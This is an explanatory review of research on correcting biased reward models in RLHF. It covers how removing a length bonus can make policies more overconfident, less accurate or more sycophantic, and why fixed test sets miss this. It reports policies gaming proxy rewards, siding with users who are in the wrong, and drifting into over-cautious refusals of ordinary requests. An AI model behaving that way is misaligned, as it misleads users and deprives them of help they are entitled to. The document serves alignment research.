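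Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and trivia accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and the drop in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The heaviest penalty also overcorrected. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training cut them off at 256. A penalty of 4 brought them back to about their original length. The changes in confidence and accuracy at that setting could be due to chance, though Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four seeds were too few to detect a real effect. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length, so the run is better evidence about excessive penalties than about a correction of the right size.

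The tests did not count refusals. Lamparth and colleagues think refusals are an unlikely explanation, partly because each answer was marked against the correct one, but a refusal would also be marked wrong and lower accuracy in the same way. They also cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with PPO and a length penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals. No one rated the policies' answers to ordinary requests, which the reward model scored during training.

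### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues propose an explanation based on hedging. Language models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and alternatives, so a policy's longer answers may also be less confident. Reward models favour confident wording, as Fein and colleagues found for Skywork-Llama-8B and four others. On this account, a length penalty encourages confident wording, while a length bonus discourages it.

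The size of the effect follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Suppose that length and confidence are jointly normal among the reference policy's answers, with correlation ρ, and that we measure both in standard deviations. If the reward model puts a weight of a on length and b on confidence, the optimal policy raises average confidence by

(b + ρa) / β

When a = 0.5, b = 0.3, ρ = −0.4 and β = 0.2, average confidence rises by 0.5 standard deviations. Removing the length bonus (a = 0) increases this rise to 1.5, and penalising length (a = −0.5) increases it to 2.5. The reward model's weight on confidence is the same in all three cases, but in the first, the length bonus offsets most of its effect.

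This explanation fits the training run, but Lamparth and colleagues did not confirm it there. To test it, they suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed. The explanation accounts better for the rise in confidence than for the larger fall in accuracy.

Sycophancy may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0) than answers that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. Perhaps it takes more words to tell people tactfully that they were wrong.

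Removing a length bonus could therefore make a policy more likely to side with users who are in the wrong. But the association is observational and depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the same models gave separate one-word verdicts on the posts, the verdicts were not reliably linked to the length of the full answers. The training run showed no clear trend as the penalty rose, with the policy abandoning correct answers under pushback 58%, 65% and 60% of the time.

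### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained against the original reward and one trained against the corrected reward.

| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Stays the same or falls | At least one changes |
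| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Under these labels, any change in another spurious feature counts as a side effect, even an improvement. A length correction that improved answers and also reduced flattery would be labelled a "success with side effects", so anyone using the scheme should report the direction of each change as well as the label.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was useful. The earlier reward model that adds 0.01 per token shows both cases. At β = 0.2, removing the whole bonus makes the policy worse, but removing 44% of it makes the policy better. At β = 0.36, removing any part of the bonus makes the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several partial corrections to find out which case applies.

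Training on mathematics gives clearer examples of overcorrection, though these don't involve reward models trained on human preferences. In *ExpThink* (2026), the harshest setting gave long correct answers no reward, the same as wrong ones. The policy learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems was 7.9%, compared with 28.8% at the default setting. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this to how the two are usually combined, including a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. Neither explanation requires a shift to another proxy.

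*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a model that estimates how well an answer will do, as the reward. The critic was biased toward short answers, and the experiment varied how much of that bias was removed. With no correction, answers became 35% shorter during training. With the full correction, they became 34% longer, and with the two settings in between, length changed by −4% and +13%. Accuracy was worse at both extremes, although the experiment does not show that length was the cause.

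### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on that distribution can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

Their proof constructs cases that look identical on the test set but have different outcomes after training. In the following version, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, which are unrelated on the test set and each have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds the three together, although only quality matters, and the correction subtracts length. The original reward model picks the better of two test answers 69.6% of the time, and the corrected one 75% of the time.

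Now suppose developers use this reward model, with β = 1, to train four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their answers.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the correction on confidence | Effect of the correction on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
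| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the original proof, length and the other spurious feature have a positive correlation, so the correction lowers that feature. The version here reverses the sign to match the explanation about hedging.)

The test set shows the same improvement from 69.6% to 75% in all four cases, because neither the test answers nor the reward model has changed. More measurements on those answers would not help, since the answers contain no information about the starting policy.

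In each of the four cases, training against the corrected reward raises quality by 1 over the starting policy, while training against the uncorrected reward would have raised it by 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the case. In the last case, the length bonus helped because that policy's longer answers were also better. A developer who trained only against the corrected reward would see the policy improve and not notice the overcorrection.

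The proof requires test answers that differ from the starting policy's own. If the test answers do come from that policy and β is known, a developer can predict the effect of training by weighting each answer by exp(score/β). This prediction becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, which favours answers that the starting policy hardly ever writes.

The theorem also doesn't make fixed tests useless, because it shows that they can fail but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with their performance in PPO.

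### What measuring the trained policy adds

According to a second theorem, one can tell the outcomes apart by measuring both trained policies. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by how true reward and other spurious features change between those two policies. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies what to measure.

It also requires things that developers rarely have, namely the true reward of the policies' answers (or a good substitute that doesn't share the reward model's biases) and a list of spurious features that they can measure separately. Each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which is difficult for counts such as bullet points because a very short answer has room for only a few. The theorem also treats both policies as exact optima and compares only averages. If a correction made half the answers overconfident and the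 other half timid, average confidence might not change.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the original and corrected reward models in best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then report correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. An automated search like the one Wang and colleagues built could suggest more features to track. A good result would still apply only to the features tracked.

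They also recommend reporting how much the scores vary before and after the correction. In the example above, subtracting length reduces the scores' standard deviation on the test set from 1.73 to 1.41. This drop weakens optimisation about as much as raising β by 22%, and a developer could mistake the resulting change in the policy for an effect of removing length.

### Re-tests of two published corrections

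Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections with best-of-64 sampling. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average score at each length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction from the activations. A one-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and five reward models chose among them with and without each correction.

For each reward model, the table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the answers chosen with each correction against those chosen without it, so 50% means no difference.

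| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
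| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When Lamparth and colleagues pooled all the prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones.

The earlier scores for egg and tax-law answers show how this can happen. Because of the bonus for tax law, a straight line fitted to all six scores rises by 0.43 per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores penalises length within each topic. The 100-word and 300-word egg answers had equal scores before the subtraction, but the longer one now scores 0.86 lower.

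On GSM8K the calibration had the opposite effect, and all five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions to the same problem. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so correcting for the overall trend adds a bonus for length. Calibration lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices by 3.6 points and changed the other four models' accuracy by 0.6 points or less.

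These results show clearly that a correction can remove a correlation across prompts without removing it within them, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining correlation does harm. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest correlation after calibration, yet its choices improved slightly. The worst win rate in the table came from the AllenAI model after the other correction, which had almost eliminated its correlation with length. Lamparth and colleagues measured no other features here, so they cannot say whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

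Lamparth also worked on the direction-removal method, which did better overall. The re-test used the same standard calibration setting for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues had done. They found that calibration raised the length-controlled win rates of DPO-trained policies by about 7 to 9.5 points. Best-of-64 sampling from a very small policy may not predict what happens in training.

### Thirty published corrections

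Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training, and found none with enough evidence of success by their standard. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these, the corrections discussed above, the evidence comes from the re-tests. Twelve others, including *ODIN*, FiMi-RM, causal regularisation and the rewriting method of Kim and colleagues, report better policies but don't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality.

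One of the five failures involves the length-balanced training data that Singhal and colleagues tried. When another team repeated this with PPO, answers shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125. A GPT-4o judge compared them with an ordinary PPO policy's answers and preferred the length-balanced policy's 25% of the time and the ordinary policy's 45%. Another failure involves a length penalty for DPO, which at one setting of β lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. Its developers described that drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is.

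The survey shows that measurements are missing, which does not mean the 30 methods failed. Most of these works predate the standard, and several report large gains that substitution would not obviously explain. The most relevant gap is that none of the 30 measured how confident a trained policy's answers are, even though shorter answers leave less room for hedging.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which shares an author with the survey, similarly argues that corrections such as *ODIN* reduce the error only on an axis "the designer anticipates". Its own method gives the policy a reward with several dimensions, but the survey puts it among the twelve unproven successes because length was the only other feature the paper reported.

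### Disagreement about what is spurious

Whether a training run shows overcorrection or substitution depends on which features count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as spurious if true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They treat stated confidence as spurious because it doesn't make an answer factually correct. But confidence that matches the chance of being right helps a user decide whether to check an answer. If confidence is part of what makes an answer good, the same training run is a case of overcorrection rather than substitution.

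The choice of true reward matters just as much. Lamparth and colleagues used trivia accuracy, which the penalty lowered. If they had used MMLU accuracy, the same run would count as harmless substitution. Length causes a similar difficulty because it often accompanies useful content. They answer that anyone who corrects for length has already decided to treat it as spurious. That determines how to apply the labels, but not whether the correction was justified.

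No independent team seems to have repeated the training run yet. Liu and colleagues came close to the recommended design when they tested BIASREDUCER, their own correction. They used GRPO to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against both the original and the corrected reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, but not for stated confidence.

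A length penalty doesn't always have serious side effects. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post on work by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes training two reasoning models on mathematics with GRPO and a length penalty. The models' written reasoning became more faithful on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, despite the concern that shorter reasoning would leave out information people need to monitor a model. The authors found some shortcuts and laziness, but nothing they considered very concerning. Their reward was for mathematics and they looked for different side effects, so the result doesn't contradict the loss of trivia accuracy.
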